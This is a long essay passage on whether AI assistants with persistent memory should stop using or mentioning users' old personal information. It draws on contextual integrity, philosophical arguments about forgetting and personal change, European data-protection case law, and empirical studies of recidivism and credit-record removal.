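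Prégent (2025) argues in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* that this reply fails for technologies that deeply unsettle norms. A new practice may have no norms of its own, so an analyst has to take them from another practice. Nissenbaum compared search engines to libraries, which keep people's borrowing confidential, and concluded that search records should be confidential too. Prégent points out that newspapers and the Yellow Pages are also public sources of information, and that a comparison with them would have favoured openness.

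Assistants with memory raise the same problem. A friend who brought up a panic attack after ten years would usually seem tactless, but a therapist might have a good reason to mention it. A diary can hold the same information for a lifetime without anyone objecting. An analyst who compared the assistant to a diary might conclude that keeping the information breaches no existing norm. The analysis would then stop, because, as Prégent emphasises, only a breach leads to the moral evaluation. Prégent also argues that people disagree about what a context's values are, and that disruptive technologies change the values along with the norms. On this view, contextual integrity can assess such technologies only in retrospect. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, adds that if courts used the theory, uncertainty about how to apply it would favour companies, which can afford to argue for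 the interpretation that suits them.

Nissenbaum has conceded that it is sometimes impossible to find relevant established norms, but argues that rival theories do no better in these cases. The concession weakens Novotny's third axiom, that norms already govern every area of life. Nissenbaum's point about rival theories is fair in the panic attack case. Under a theory based on consent, the answer would depend on whether the woman had agreed to the memory feature, and she may well have turned it on without imagining a conversation ten years later. Prégent also admits that there is no clear threshold for calling a technology disruptive. Existing norms seem clear enough to rule out an assistant putting someone's diagnosis in an email to a colleague. They give much less guidance about how long it may go on mentioning the diagnosis to the person who disclosed it.

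Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist who also spoke at the symposium, recommends using contextual integrity together with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that limits personal data to what a purpose requires. This principle can be a reason not to keep an old entry that is no longer needed, even where people have no settled expectations about its age. An assistant helping with a talk in 2036 probably doesn't need a record of one panic attack in 2026, since the woman can say if she is still nervous.

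## Moral arguments for disregarding old information, and the objections

People don't yet have settled expectations of assistants, so anyone who thinks an assistant should disregard a user's old panic attack needs a reason that doesn't depend on an existing norm. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered four main reasons for disregarding old information: people need a fresh start, they change, digital storage has removed the protection that forgetting gave, and remembering can itself wrong someone. Disregarding information can mean erasing it, or keeping it but no longer using or mentioning it. Most of these writers had courts, employers and search engines in mind, so their arguments may not apply to a program that talks only to the person the information is about.

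### The fresh start

Blanchette and Johnson, in *Data retention and the panoptic society*, defend what they call social forgetfulness, which gives people a second chance by letting them leave their past behind. Their argument has roughly three premises:

1. Society benefits when people who have made mistakes can reform.
2. People can reform only if others stop acting on those mistakes.
3. Others will keep acting on the mistakes as long as records of them are easy to find.

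If all three are true, institutions should dispose of such records after a time.

The first premise refers to society because writers had usually presented privacy as an individual's interest, and policymakers had usually put law enforcement or efficient administration ahead of it. Blanchette and Johnson argue that a democracy needs citizens who can make plans and think critically, and that people who expect everything they do to be held against them later will hesitate to act. Bankruptcy law supports their approach, since it came to forgive debtors partly because this also served creditors. Blanchette and Johnson accept that people must answer for what they do, because a society that never held anyone to account wouldn't produce responsible citizens either.

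The second premise is too strong. Many people stop drinking while their friends know about the drinking, and some succeed because their friends know. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that reform is harder when others keep treating a person according to their past.

A more serious objection concerns the third premise, that people will keep acting on any record they can find. Blanchette and Johnson recount that Westin and Baker, in a 1972 study of computer databanks, contrasted "forgive-and-forget" record-keeping with a policy of "preserve but evaluate". Under the second policy, a lender would keep the record of an unpaid bill but read it alongside the fifteen years of paid bills since. A complete record could help someone who had reformed, because it would contain evidence of the change.

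The reply is that people who read records often have little reason to be fair. Credit bureaus looked especially hard for unfavourable information, because excluding bad risks is more efficient than finding good ones. A lender who turns someone down over an old debt may be acting sensibly, but if every lender does so, the applicant never gets a chance to show that he has changed. This reply is convincing when many institutions rely on the same record, but weaker when the only reader knows the person well and has nothing to gain by excluding him.

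### Personal change

Someone who needs no second chance might still object that old information describes a person who no longer exists. The best-known philosophical basis for this objection is Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Parfit defines psychological connectedness as direct links between different times in a life, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a certain day when she was twenty, but she is continuous with her younger self if on each day in between she remembered the day before. Connectedness is a matter of degree, like a nation's survival after a conquest.

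Parfit applied this idea to punishment and promises. Extended to old information, the argument is:

1. When a morally important relation holds to a lesser degree, it may matter less.
2. How far the past counts against someone depends on how connected they are to the person they were.
3. Connectedness usually weakens over time.

The past would then count for less as it ages, and perhaps eventually for nothing. Parfit compared a convict's later self to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment in proportion to his part in the crime, but he claimed only that his view of identity made this conclusion more plausible. He also thought that forgetting a crime was probably not enough to excuse it, and that changes of character mattered more.

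Many people seem to share the intuition. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Mott asked 275 people about John, who drives home drunk without hitting anything. Police identify him from a video the next day in one version, and up to thirty years later in others. The more time had passed, the less people agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him. Another 277 people gave similar answers about a friend who criticises John severely. The effects were modest. Elapsed time accounted for about 10% of the variation in answers about punishment and 7% in answers about criticism. People's ratings of how connected the later John was to the earlier one statistically explained part of both effects.

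Mott then held the elapsed time constant in versions where John shoplifts an MP3 player in his first year of college and someone finds out four years after he graduates. Participants thought criticism and punishment were less fitting if John had changed from a punk into a sporty fraternity member, or the reverse, than if he had stayed the same. Their answers about whether John had become a better person didn't explain the difference. This supports the idea that elapsed time matters partly as a sign of personal change.

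Clarke argues in *Still Guilty* that people who are blameworthy for an act remain so forever, even if they no longer have any of the relevant psychological states they had when they did it. On this view, how far the past counts against someone doesn't depend on their psychological connectedness to their earlier self. Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, object that this makes blame for an old act independent of everything distinctive about the person's present psychology. Ramsoomair (2021), in *Answering for the past*, distinguishes altering one's character from replacing it to define when people stop having to answer for what they did. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, but an assistant rarely needs to know whether anyone is to blame. For example, a woman who had a panic attack may not want to be reminded of it, even though it was nobody's fault.

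In *Oblivion*, Gomes de Andrade gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on blame. *Oblivion* distinguishes the right to privacy, which protects private facts from exposure, from the right to identity, which protects people from misrepresentation. Old information can misrepresent someone even if it was accurate and is already public, because it presents a past self as the present one. Gomes de Andrade therefore argues for a right to be different from oneself, meaning from the person one used to be.

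The argument makes the doubtful assumption that individuals decide what counts as misrepresenting them. Gomes de Andrade would apply the right when outdated information doesn't match the identity someone now wishes to convey, but a dishonest financial adviser may wish to appear honest. Defenders of free speech also object that a right to delete information about oneself is a right to stop other people talking. Gomes de Andrade replies that the right corrects a person's public image and doesn't hide the person from society. The right also gives way when the past matters to public safety or trust, as when a manager who once abused a position for financial gain applies for a similar one. With these limits, the argument supports a claim to fair and current representation, which is much weaker than a claim to control one's image.

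People also don't always regard their past as belonging to someone else. Mott cites experiments by Kevin Tobia in which people agreed more strongly that someone was still the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. A man who has stopped drinking may see his recovery as the achievement of the same person who had the bad year. He can believe that year happened to him and still object to hearing about it while planning a wedding menu.

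### The loss of ordinary forgetting

For most of history, forgetting was easy and remembering took effort. Mayer-Schönberger argues in *Delete* (2009) that cheap storage and good search have reversed this. In a review, Blanchette summarises the argument: forgetting helps people generalise from experience and act in the present. It also lets them speak without fear that a remark will damage them years later. Digital storage removes this protection because keeping information no longer requires a conscious act. Mayer-Schönberger concludes that society should make forgetting the default again.

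This conclusion assumes that ordinary forgetting was worth protecting, and critics can reply that a biological limit is not a norm. Eyesight is limited too, but glasses don't violate any rule about how far people ought to see. Forgetting is also a poorly designed moral protection, if it is one at all, because memory discards the wrong things. Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, describes struggling to remember a grandmother's voice while vividly remembering a faculty meeting where the microphone was accidentally on.

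A defender of Mayer-Schönberger can answer that people built norms around the limit. Someone who confided in a friend didn't need to ask the friend to forget the details, because the friend would forget most of them anyway. Blanchette and Johnson make a similar point about institutions. The cost of filing cabinets acted as a retention policy, often without institutions recognising it as one, until storage became cheap and the default changed. A protection that nobody designed can still be worth keeping, but someone has to show that it did good, and the most convincing evidence is that it gave people room to change. The loss of ordinary forgetting therefore explains why old information has become a problem, but the other arguments are needed to show what is wrong with using it.

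Blanchette also doubts the factual premise that digital storage ends forgetting. File formats become obsolete, drives fail and every archive leaves things out. In 1998, Westchester County in New York still had its first book of records from 1684 but couldn't read its computer tapes from 1977. Assistants lose information too, but sometimes they keep a fact and lose only its date and the reason it was shared. Basu notes that people reconstruct a memory when they recall it, so a friend's memory of the panic attack might soften as the friend watches later talks go well. A stored entry keeps the same wording unless something rewrites it.

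*When Folly Is Forever*, a review of *Delete* from the American think tank EPPC, denies that memory is the real problem. In one of the book's cautionary tales, about a woman's post on a social network, the review blames the blurring of public and private life. It adds that a little self-censorship may do people good. This is reasonable for public posts but less convincing for private assistants. A woman who asks a program for help with panic attacks isn't publishing anything, and she can't get that help if she censors herself.

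### The duty of the one who remembers

Basu, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, makes a more demanding argument, which places a duty on whoever remembers:

1. A belief about someone can wrong them, even if the believer never reveals it.
2. People's identities depend partly on the stories that others hold about them.
3. Keeping a story that no longer fits someone interferes with their ability to shape who they are.
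4. People who hold such a story therefore have a duty to let it go, unless a stronger reason outweighs it.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, who describes "letting go" as weeding out stories that no longer fit and making new ones that do. Basu gives the example of parents who, after their child comes out, still think of the child as the person they had expected. They wrong the child by clinging to the old story, even if they never say anything.

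Basu's idea of forgetting covers more than erasure. It includes archiving, in which a memory becomes harder to recall because it no longer seems important, and siloing, in which someone keeps a memory separate so that it plays no part in other thoughts. A friend who saw an embarrassing moment can fulfil the duty to forget by siloing the memory.

One objection is that people can't forget at will, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Basu answers that people have some indirect control, since memories often fade when people don't dwell on them, and cites experiments in which participants forgot lists of words when instructed to. This objection has little force for software, because a company can design memory so that entries expire or are left out of answers.

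The first premise is harder to defend. It is hard to see how keeping an entry in a store for ten years wrongs anyone if it never affects an answer. Basu concedes in a footnote that there might be no duty to forget if people could remember something without letting it affect them, but adds that keeping it from affecting them is already a way of treating it as forgotten. People can't reliably keep what they remember from affecting them, but software can come much closer, as Claude's setting for pausing memory shows. For assistants, Basu's argument therefore supports a duty not to use or mention old information more strongly than it supports a duty to erase it.

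An assistant may not have beliefs in the sense the argument requires, and a program can't owe anyone an apology. If there is a duty, it falls on the company that decides which old entries the software puts back into a conversation.

### The case for remembering

Basu allows other considerations to defeat the duty to forget, and one of the strongest is what people owe to victims. Forgetting an atrocity can further insult those who suffered it, and Basu accepts that some crimes should perhaps stay on record forever. Private wrongs can raise the same issue. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant over several months about her husband's threats. Ten years later, he has reformed and would like everyone to forget. She may still need the dates in court, or want to remind herself why she left. His wish gives her assistant little reason to delete a record she made for her own protection.

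Historians also need records that the people in them might want erased. *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, an essay in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that societies and individuals should remember where possible, but that in some times and places more forgetting is the only safe choice. Gomes de Andrade suggests that researchers can often use anonymous data. Blanchette describes another compromise, a closed archive of several million records from a bankrupt Silicon Valley law firm. It could help researchers study the dot-com boom without disclosing clients' secrets. Future historians might value people's chats with assistants too, but that is no reason for an assistant to bring up old chats with the user.

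Continuity of care is a stronger reason for an assistant to remember, and the penicillin allergy is a simple example. *Total Recall*, a 2009 book that Blanchette reviews alongside *Delete*, describes the engineer Gordon Bell's attempt to keep a digital record of his whole life. Bell expects doctors to do better with detailed records of symptoms, diet and test results than with patients' vague accounts.

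Bell also values self-knowledge, and concludes that a better memory is worth having even when it hurts. Someone who wonders why every winter goes badly might learn more from five years of entries than from trying to remember. Blanchette objects that, for Freud, forgetting actively helps form the self, so a fuller record wouldn't necessarily bring more self-knowledge. Burkell (2016), in *Remembering Me*, likewise treats forgetting as a psychological necessity. These objections support letting people choose when to look at a record more than they support destroying it.

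Mayer-Schönberger considers two alternatives to forgetting. People could learn to give old information less weight, or technology could present each fact with its full history. He objects that no record will be complete until it includes people's thoughts. But context doesn't have to be complete to prevent most misunderstandings, and a date is often enough to show that a description may no longer fit. Dates and context largely answer the complaint that old information misrepresents people. They don't help the man with the wedding menu, who wouldn't want to read "You had a bad year with alcohol five years ago and haven't drunk since" alongside the menu, even though it is accurate, dated and fair.

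There are other options besides adding context and deleting. Thouvenin, Burkert and colleagues propose that organisations consider restricting access to information, restricting its use or transferring it elsewhere before they delete it. Their criteria for choosing include the information's relevance, impact and redundancy, and whether deletion would work. *Political Forgetting* (2026) defines forgetting in public life as a coordinated reduction in an issue's prominence. An assistant could similarly keep the bad year on file but not mention it until the user raises it.

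### The user as both subject and audience

Disputes about old information usually set the person it describes against the people who want to know it. But when someone talks to a private assistant, the person described is also the person who reads the answer. This matters because, as Koops (2011) notes in *Forgetting Footprints, Shunning Shadows*, the literature on the right to be forgotten covers both an interest in having others forget one's past and an interest in being able to forget it oneself, which in practice means not having others confront one with it.

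A private assistant is a much smaller threat to the interest in having others forget, because it doesn't decide whether the user gets a job or a flat, and no employer reads its answers. Most of the fresh start argument therefore doesn't apply to it, since that argument was about institutions excluding people because of old records. A milder problem is that old information can still influence the assistant's advice. If a user had trouble with debt at 22, the assistant might still steer him towards cautious budgets at 35, and he might never learn why. The full argument also applies whenever the assistant writes to someone else for him or another person uses his account.

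An assistant can make it harder than a search engine does for people to avoid facing their past. A search engine shows an old article to someone who looks for it, and a diary stays shut until its owner opens it, but an assistant can bring up a bad year during an unrelated request, as a fact about who the user is. The harm resembles what an adult feels when she visits parents who still treat her as a difficult fifteen-year-old. She can feel it even if everything they remember is true and they tell no one else, because she has changed since then.

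Part of the argument from personal change still applies to assistants. Its claims about punishment hardly matter, since an assistant doesn't punish anyone. But people use assistants to think through decisions, so it matters how an assistant portrays them to themselves. Suppose the woman who once had a panic attack asks whether to apply for a job that involves public speaking. If the assistant advises her as if she were still a nervous beginner, following that advice could help make the outdated description true again. Ambrose has the same worry about search results, drawing on the idea that people shape their own moral lives and need room to experiment.

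Basu's argument also still applies, because the duty to let go of a story that no longer fits doesn't depend on anyone else hearing it. Basu's more specific rule is that people should forget what they learn by violating someone's privacy. It usually doesn't apply here, since the user gave the assistant the information herself. Mayer-Schönberger's argument now concerns the user's own forgetting. She might have stopped thinking about the panic attack years ago if nothing had reminded her.

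This harm is often small, because the user can tell the assistant that she has changed, and one clumsy reminder does little damage. But correcting the assistant makes her revisit the subject she wanted to leave alone, and she can't correct it if she doesn't notice that it is using the old information. The harm also varies between people, and someone who still counts his sober days may feel none. So the harm is a good reason for an assistant to be slow to raise a painful subject, but a poor reason to erase the record without asking.

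Since the user is both the subject and the audience of the stored information, her own wishes can settle most conflicts. No other reader loses access to information if she has an entry about herself deleted, so objections based on free speech and public safety rarely arise. But she may want different things at different times. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. When he is middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to consent to revoking it. His wife may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that her present husband can't release her from a promise she made to someone else.

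A user early in recovery might give his assistant a similar instruction, to remind him of the bad year whenever he asks about alcohol, even if he later tells it to stop. Five years later, he does. Parfit observes that most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from a commitment. Addiction can cloud judgment, but if the user is clearly well, the assistant should follow his present wishes. To side with his earlier self, it would have to decide when he had become a different person, and that question may have no precise answer on Parfit's view.

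Entries about other people are different because the user is their audience but not their subject. Dana and the friend may not know that the entries about Dana's salary and the friend's diagnosis exist, and they can't correct them or ask the assistant to stop using them.

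## Legal time limits on personal information and the evidence behind them

Courts and legislatures have had to decide when a debt record, conviction record or newspaper story is old enough for people to object to its use. They either weigh the time that has passed along with everything else in the case, or set a retention period, a fixed time after which the holder must delete a record or stop using it.

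### Google Spain and information "no longer relevant"

In early 1998, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although the debt proceedings had ended long before. He complained to Spain's data protection agency, which told Google to remove the links. The agency refused to act against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the notices' publication to attract bidders. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced.

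In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that an organisation can start out processing accurate data lawfully and later be breaking the law, because its purposes no longer require the data. This includes, in particular, data that are "no longer relevant" or are excessive, given those purposes and the time that has passed.

The Court assessed the links against Google's purposes, which differed from the newspaper's, so the notices could stay on the newspaper's website even though Google had to remove its links to them. The Court reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured profile that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. An assistant's user model is also a profile, assembled from scattered remarks, though usually only the user sees the answers it shapes.

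The CJEU added that processing needs a legal ground for as long as it continues. Costeja González didn't have to show that the links had harmed him. His rights outweighed Google's commercial interest and, as a rule, the public's interest in finding the notices by searching for his name. The Court said the result could be different for someone with a role in public life.

"No longer relevant" is a slightly misleading name for this test, because a cautious lender might still have wanted to know about the debts. The better objection was that the lender's interest couldn't justify showing them to everyone who searched for his name, which makes the case closer to lapsed permission than to lost relevance. The Court mentioned that the notices were sensitive and that 16 years had passed by the time it ruled, but it didn't say how much each fact counted or whether six years would have been enough.

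### Accuracy, storage limitation and erasure

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, keeps the directive's main rules about time. Article 5's accuracy rule requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. Its storage limitation rule lets organisations keep data in identifiable form no longer than their purposes require, although archives, researchers and statisticians may keep data for longer.

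Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. They can have their data erased when an organisation no longer needs it, when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for processing it, or when the organisation has processed it unlawfully. They can also object to processing that an organisation bases on its own "legitimate interests", and the organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Exceptions protect freedom of expression and legal claims, among other things.

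The GDPR deals less directly with permission that has lapsed without anyone saying so than with information that has become false or is no longer needed. Its accuracy rule covers "Dana pays the bills" after the couple separate, and its storage limitation rule covers the finished course of antibiotics. Neither clearly covers the record of the user's bad year of drinking, which is still accurate and still helps the assistant choose recipes. To stop the assistant from mentioning it, the user would probably have to object or withdraw his consent.

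One part of the GDPR resembles Nissenbaum's test. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests must consider what people reasonably expect, including what they could have expected when it collected their data. The person who confided in ChatGPT before it had persistent memory could use this rule to argue that nobody in 2023 would have expected the conversation to shape answers years later.

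The rights also belong to living people who have never used the assistant. Dana could ask the company to erase the old salary, but only if Dana knew about the entry. *Right to be forgotten* (2025), a factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a 2024 case about a Hungarian town that had collected residents' data to distribute pandemic aid. The CJEU ruled that a regulator may order an organisation to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked, and even if the data did not come from the person they describe. A regulator would still have to find the entry about Dana and decide that it was unlawful.

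### Weighing time in newspaper archives

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights. It has considered elapsed time most fully in a case about a doctor known as G. In 1994, while under the influence of alcohol, G. caused a car accident that killed two people and injured three. The Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named G. in a short article. G. received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008, *Le Soir* put its archive online, and the article began to appear in searches for G.'s name. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the name with an X, and the publisher argued that the order violated freedom of expression.

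In the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), twelve judges out of seventeen sided with the Belgian courts. The Court listed seven criteria for requests to change an online news archive:

- the nature of the information;
- the time since the events and since publication, in print and online;
- whether the information is still of interest;
- whether the person is well known, and how the person has behaved since;
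- the harm done by keeping the information online;
- how easy it is to find in the archive;
- the effect of the change on freedom of expression, especially press freedom.

How much the second criterion counts depends on the others. The Court said some offences are so serious that time doesn't alter their significance, but that this accident, though tragic, wasn't one of them. It contrasted G. with two people convicted of murdering a well-known actor in Germany. In an earlier case, it had accepted a German court's refusal to remove their names from old reports. The public still had an interest in the murder, and the two had approached the press themselves after their conviction.

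The Court considers the public's interest and the person's fame at the time of the request. It noted that someone who has dropped out of public view may return to it, so a request that would succeed today could fail in ten years, which is another case of revival.

Google Spain didn't require proof of harm, but in Hurbain v Belgium the European Court of Human Rights required a well-supported claim of serious harm before a newspaper has to alter its archive. The difference makes sense, because removing a search link leaves the historical record intact. Five judges dissented in Hurbain. In *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium*, Media Defence, which supports journalists in court, called the ruling an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten.

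Courts can also limit who sees old information without erasing it. The factsheet describes the case of Manni, an Italian businessman who wanted a public company register to stop linking him to a bankrupt company. The CJEU did not give him a general right to erasure, because people who do business with companies need to know about their past. It accepted that in exceptional cases, after enough time, a register might show such data only to people with a specific interest in it.

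Weighing each case individually can take all these differences into account, but it is slow and hard to predict. G. first wrote to *Le Soir* in 2010, and the dispute over one article of around twenty lines lasted thirteen years.

### Fixed retention periods

Fixed periods avoid most of this uncertainty. In England and Wales, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes most convictions "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. Since changes in 2023, a prison sentence of up to a year becomes spent one year after it ends, and a sentence of between one and four years becomes spent four years after it ends. Most longer sentences take seven years, but some for serious violent, sexual or terrorist offences never become spent. Once a conviction is spent, the person can usually answer "no" when an employer asks about convictions, though employers can still ask about many spent convictions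 for some jobs, such as work with children. The state keeps its record, so the Act mainly limits who may use the information and for what.

In the United States, federal law requires credit agencies to remove personal bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. Companies that sell criminal records may not report arrests more than seven years old.

Private organisations may want to keep personal information for longer than the state makes it public. When German courts free insolvent people from their remaining debts, an official website publishes the decision for six months. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, copied these decisions and kept them for three years under an industry code of conduct that the regulator had approved. Two people who had been freed from their debts in 2020 and 2021 asked SCHUFA to delete its copies of their decisions, and it refused.

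The CJEU's *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether someone is likely to repay. But the German legislature had decided that after six months a person's interests outweigh the public's interest in seeing that their debts were discharged. The discharge was also meant to let people take part in economic life again, which is hard if lenders continue to hold it against them. The Court concluded that SCHUFA couldn't keep its copies for longer than the public register did. The industry's code of conduct couldn't justify longer storage, because it can't set weaker conditions than the GDPR. The Court left German judges to decide whether SCHUFA could hold copies during the first six months.

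The SCHUFA judgment is a clear example of permission to store information expiring while the information is still true and useful to lenders. A record of the discharge harms the borrower because lenders consider it relevant.

Legislators and officials often set these time limits without much evidence. For example, one rule barred people from working in secure areas of American ports for seven years after certain convictions. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, knew of no empirical basis for the number and suggested that seven years might be common because people feel that "5 years is too short and 10 years is too long".

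### When an old arrest stops predicting a new one

Criminologists can test such periods by measuring how long an old arrest continues to predict a new one. They use the hazard rate, which is the share of people with no new arrest so far who are arrested in a given year. If police arrest 1,000 people for the first time, then rearrest 200 of them in the first year and another 80 in the second, the hazard rate in the second year is 80 out of the remaining 800, or 10%. This rate is the relevant risk for an employer whose applicant was arrested once, years ago.

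In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway used police records for 13,160 men born in 1958 who had lived in Philadelphia throughout their teens. They compared the later arrest risk of men with and without a record. The gap shrank quickly at first and then more slowly. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary in *Megan Kurlychek*, the risks become similar after six or seven years but do not match. The researchers' companion study, *Enduring Risk* (2007), used police contacts of people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, and also found the two risks converging, according to Blumstein and Nakamura.

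Birth cohorts include people who were never arrested, which makes the comparison possible, but few people in them have an old record and nothing since. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore started with the more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980, and used state records to follow them for up to 27 years. They focused on people first arrested at 16, 18 or 20. For three types of crime, they calculated how many years without another arrest it took for the hazard to fall to the arrest rate of the general population of the same age:

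| First arrest | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

On this measure, a single seven-year limit would be too short for a robbery at 16 and more than twice as long as necessary for a burglary at 20. But the general population is a lenient standard, because its arrest rate, about 10% a year at these points, includes repeat arrests of the same people.

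The comparison with people who had never been arrested was stricter. Their yearly risk was below 3% even at 16, and the risk for people with a record approached that level but was still higher after 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore had to choose how much extra risk to accept. If an employer accepts a risk up to five percentage points higher, someone first arrested at 18 has to wait 4.8 years after a property crime or 8 years after a violent one. Because the comparison risk is under 3%, this employer could be accepting more than twice the risk. A less tolerant employer would require a longer wait.

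These waiting times may be too short. The New York records leave out arrests in other states, and the researchers expected that studying convictions instead of arrests would give longer times. Waiting times may also differ in other places. In a Dutch study, Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) found that young people with a first conviction needed about ten years to resemble people without one.

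A falling hazard also doesn't prove that anyone has changed. If half of the 1,000 people always had a 40% risk of arrest each year and the other half always had a 2% risk, the hazard would be 21% in the first year. By the sixth, it would be only 5%, because most of the high-risk people would have been arrested again and left the group being measured, though nobody's risk would have changed. People do change, and Blumstein and Nakamura cite evidence that ageing, stable marriage and work all help them to stop offending. But hazard rates alone aren't enough to tell how much of the fall comes from personal change and how much from this sorting. An employer may not care about the cause, but the moral argument that people outgrow their past depends on actual change.

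Some researchers think that employers rely too heavily on elapsed time. *Redeemed Compared to Whom* (Dewitt, Bushway and colleagues, 2017) criticises the "almost singular importance" of time since the last offence in background checks. It proposes comparing applicants with the level of risk that employers already accept among staff without records, a standard that a sizable minority of people with a criminal history would meet. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) argues for estimating a person's risk at the time of the background check, not as of their last contact with the justice system. An estimate made eight years after sentencing can take into account that the person hasn't been arrested since, which the judge couldn't have known.

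### When a bankruptcy leaves the credit file

*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) examined the effects of removing bankruptcies from American credit reports after the ten-year legal limit. Once the bankruptcy was removed, people's credit scores jumped, and they obtained more bank cards with higher total limits. The boost was largest for the more creditworthy people. Later, they had lower scores and missed more payments than predicted by their scores from before the removal, which had taken the bankruptcy into account.

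Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse", because lenders became worse at judging risk. The later missed payments suggest that a ten-year-old bankruptcy was still relevant to lending. But the people did worse than even the fuller scores had predicted. One possible reason is that the new cards let them borrow more than they could repay, in which case the time limit harmed some of the people it was supposed to help.

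A later American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem*, used the fact that bankruptcy flags are removed from different people's files at different times. Removing the flag led to a large rise in credit limits and more borrowing, but had no measurable effect on employment or earnings. Among otherwise similar people, a hidden bankruptcy still strongly predicted trouble with credit but didn't predict how they did at work. A bankruptcy of a given age could therefore be relevant to a bank but not to an employer. To reflect this difference, a retention period has to depend on how the record is used as well as its type.

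In Sweden, removing records earlier did seem to help people find work. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information*, Bos and Liberman studied a policy change that shortened how long some people's past defaults stayed public. People whose defaults disappeared sooner were more likely to have a job and had higher incomes. The two studies cover different countries and kinds of record, so they don't necessarily conflict. Bos and Liberman also point out that the consequences of a visible default may encourage people to repay, which is a reason to keep old records even if they don't predict anything.

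### Why prediction can't settle permission

These studies are good evidence that records usually become less relevant over time, at rates that depend on the type of record, the person's age and what the record is used for. They can also show that a limit is badly chosen. For example, a rule barring people from a job for twenty years after a burglary committed at age 20 would be hard to defend as a way to reduce risk.

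But even when information predicts something, people may not be entitled to use it. Being 20 instead of 40 also predicts arrest, yet few people would conclude that employers may refuse everyone aged 20. Musto's results don't show that the ten-year limit is wrong either. A legislature may decide that former bankrupts deserve another chance even though lenders will lose some money. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing bankruptcy flags benefits former bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare modestly. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how much weight a society gives to the welfare of former bankrupts.

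The choice of comparison is also partly moral. Blumstein and Nakamura could calculate the waiting time for any level of tolerance, but they couldn't determine from their data how much extra risk an employer ought to accept.

The man who stopped drinking might also not want his assistant to mention his bad year, even if that year perfectly predicted a relapse. In Sartor's terms, a hazard study can help estimate the benefit of using information, B(t), but it is little help in estimating the harm, H(t), when the harm is embarrassment or the loss of a fresh start.

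### When is personalisation complete?

The purpose of an auction notice ends when the property is sold. Companies usually keep memories to personalise answers, and it is much harder to say when that purpose ends, because almost any fact, even one about a finished course of antibiotics, might improve a future answer. If the purpose is personalisation in general, storage limitation may not require the company to delete anything while the user keeps the account.

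EU law gives two reasons to reject this reading. The purpose of collecting data must be "specified", and in 2013 the EU's data protection regulators said in a joint opinion that "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague without more detail. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), which involved a similarly open-ended purpose, the CJEU ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without any limit on time or any distinction between types of data. An assistant's memory serves the user more directly than advertising does, so a court might allow longer periods. But the company would still be arguing that any old fact might turn out to be useful.

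Narrower purposes, such as helping someone through a course of antibiotics, would make the question answerable. A company could have its software assign one to each entry when the entry is created. The software would sometimes guess wrong, but even a rough purpose would give the company a reason to review the entry later.

British guidance is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets no general time limits, but it expects organisations to justify how long they keep data, review this regularly, and not keep data indefinitely "just in case". Many memory entries fit that description. The ICO's January 2026 report on AI agents lists the risk that companies will define their purposes for using personal data too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks.

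Recent changes to the law have mostly left these rules unchanged. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier to process data for certain purposes, such as preventing crime, but keeps storage limitation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards that include an unconditional right to object. This right would matter for lapsed permission because a user could end a company's use of an old fact without giving a reason, even if the company had compelling grounds to continue, though the user would still have to act.

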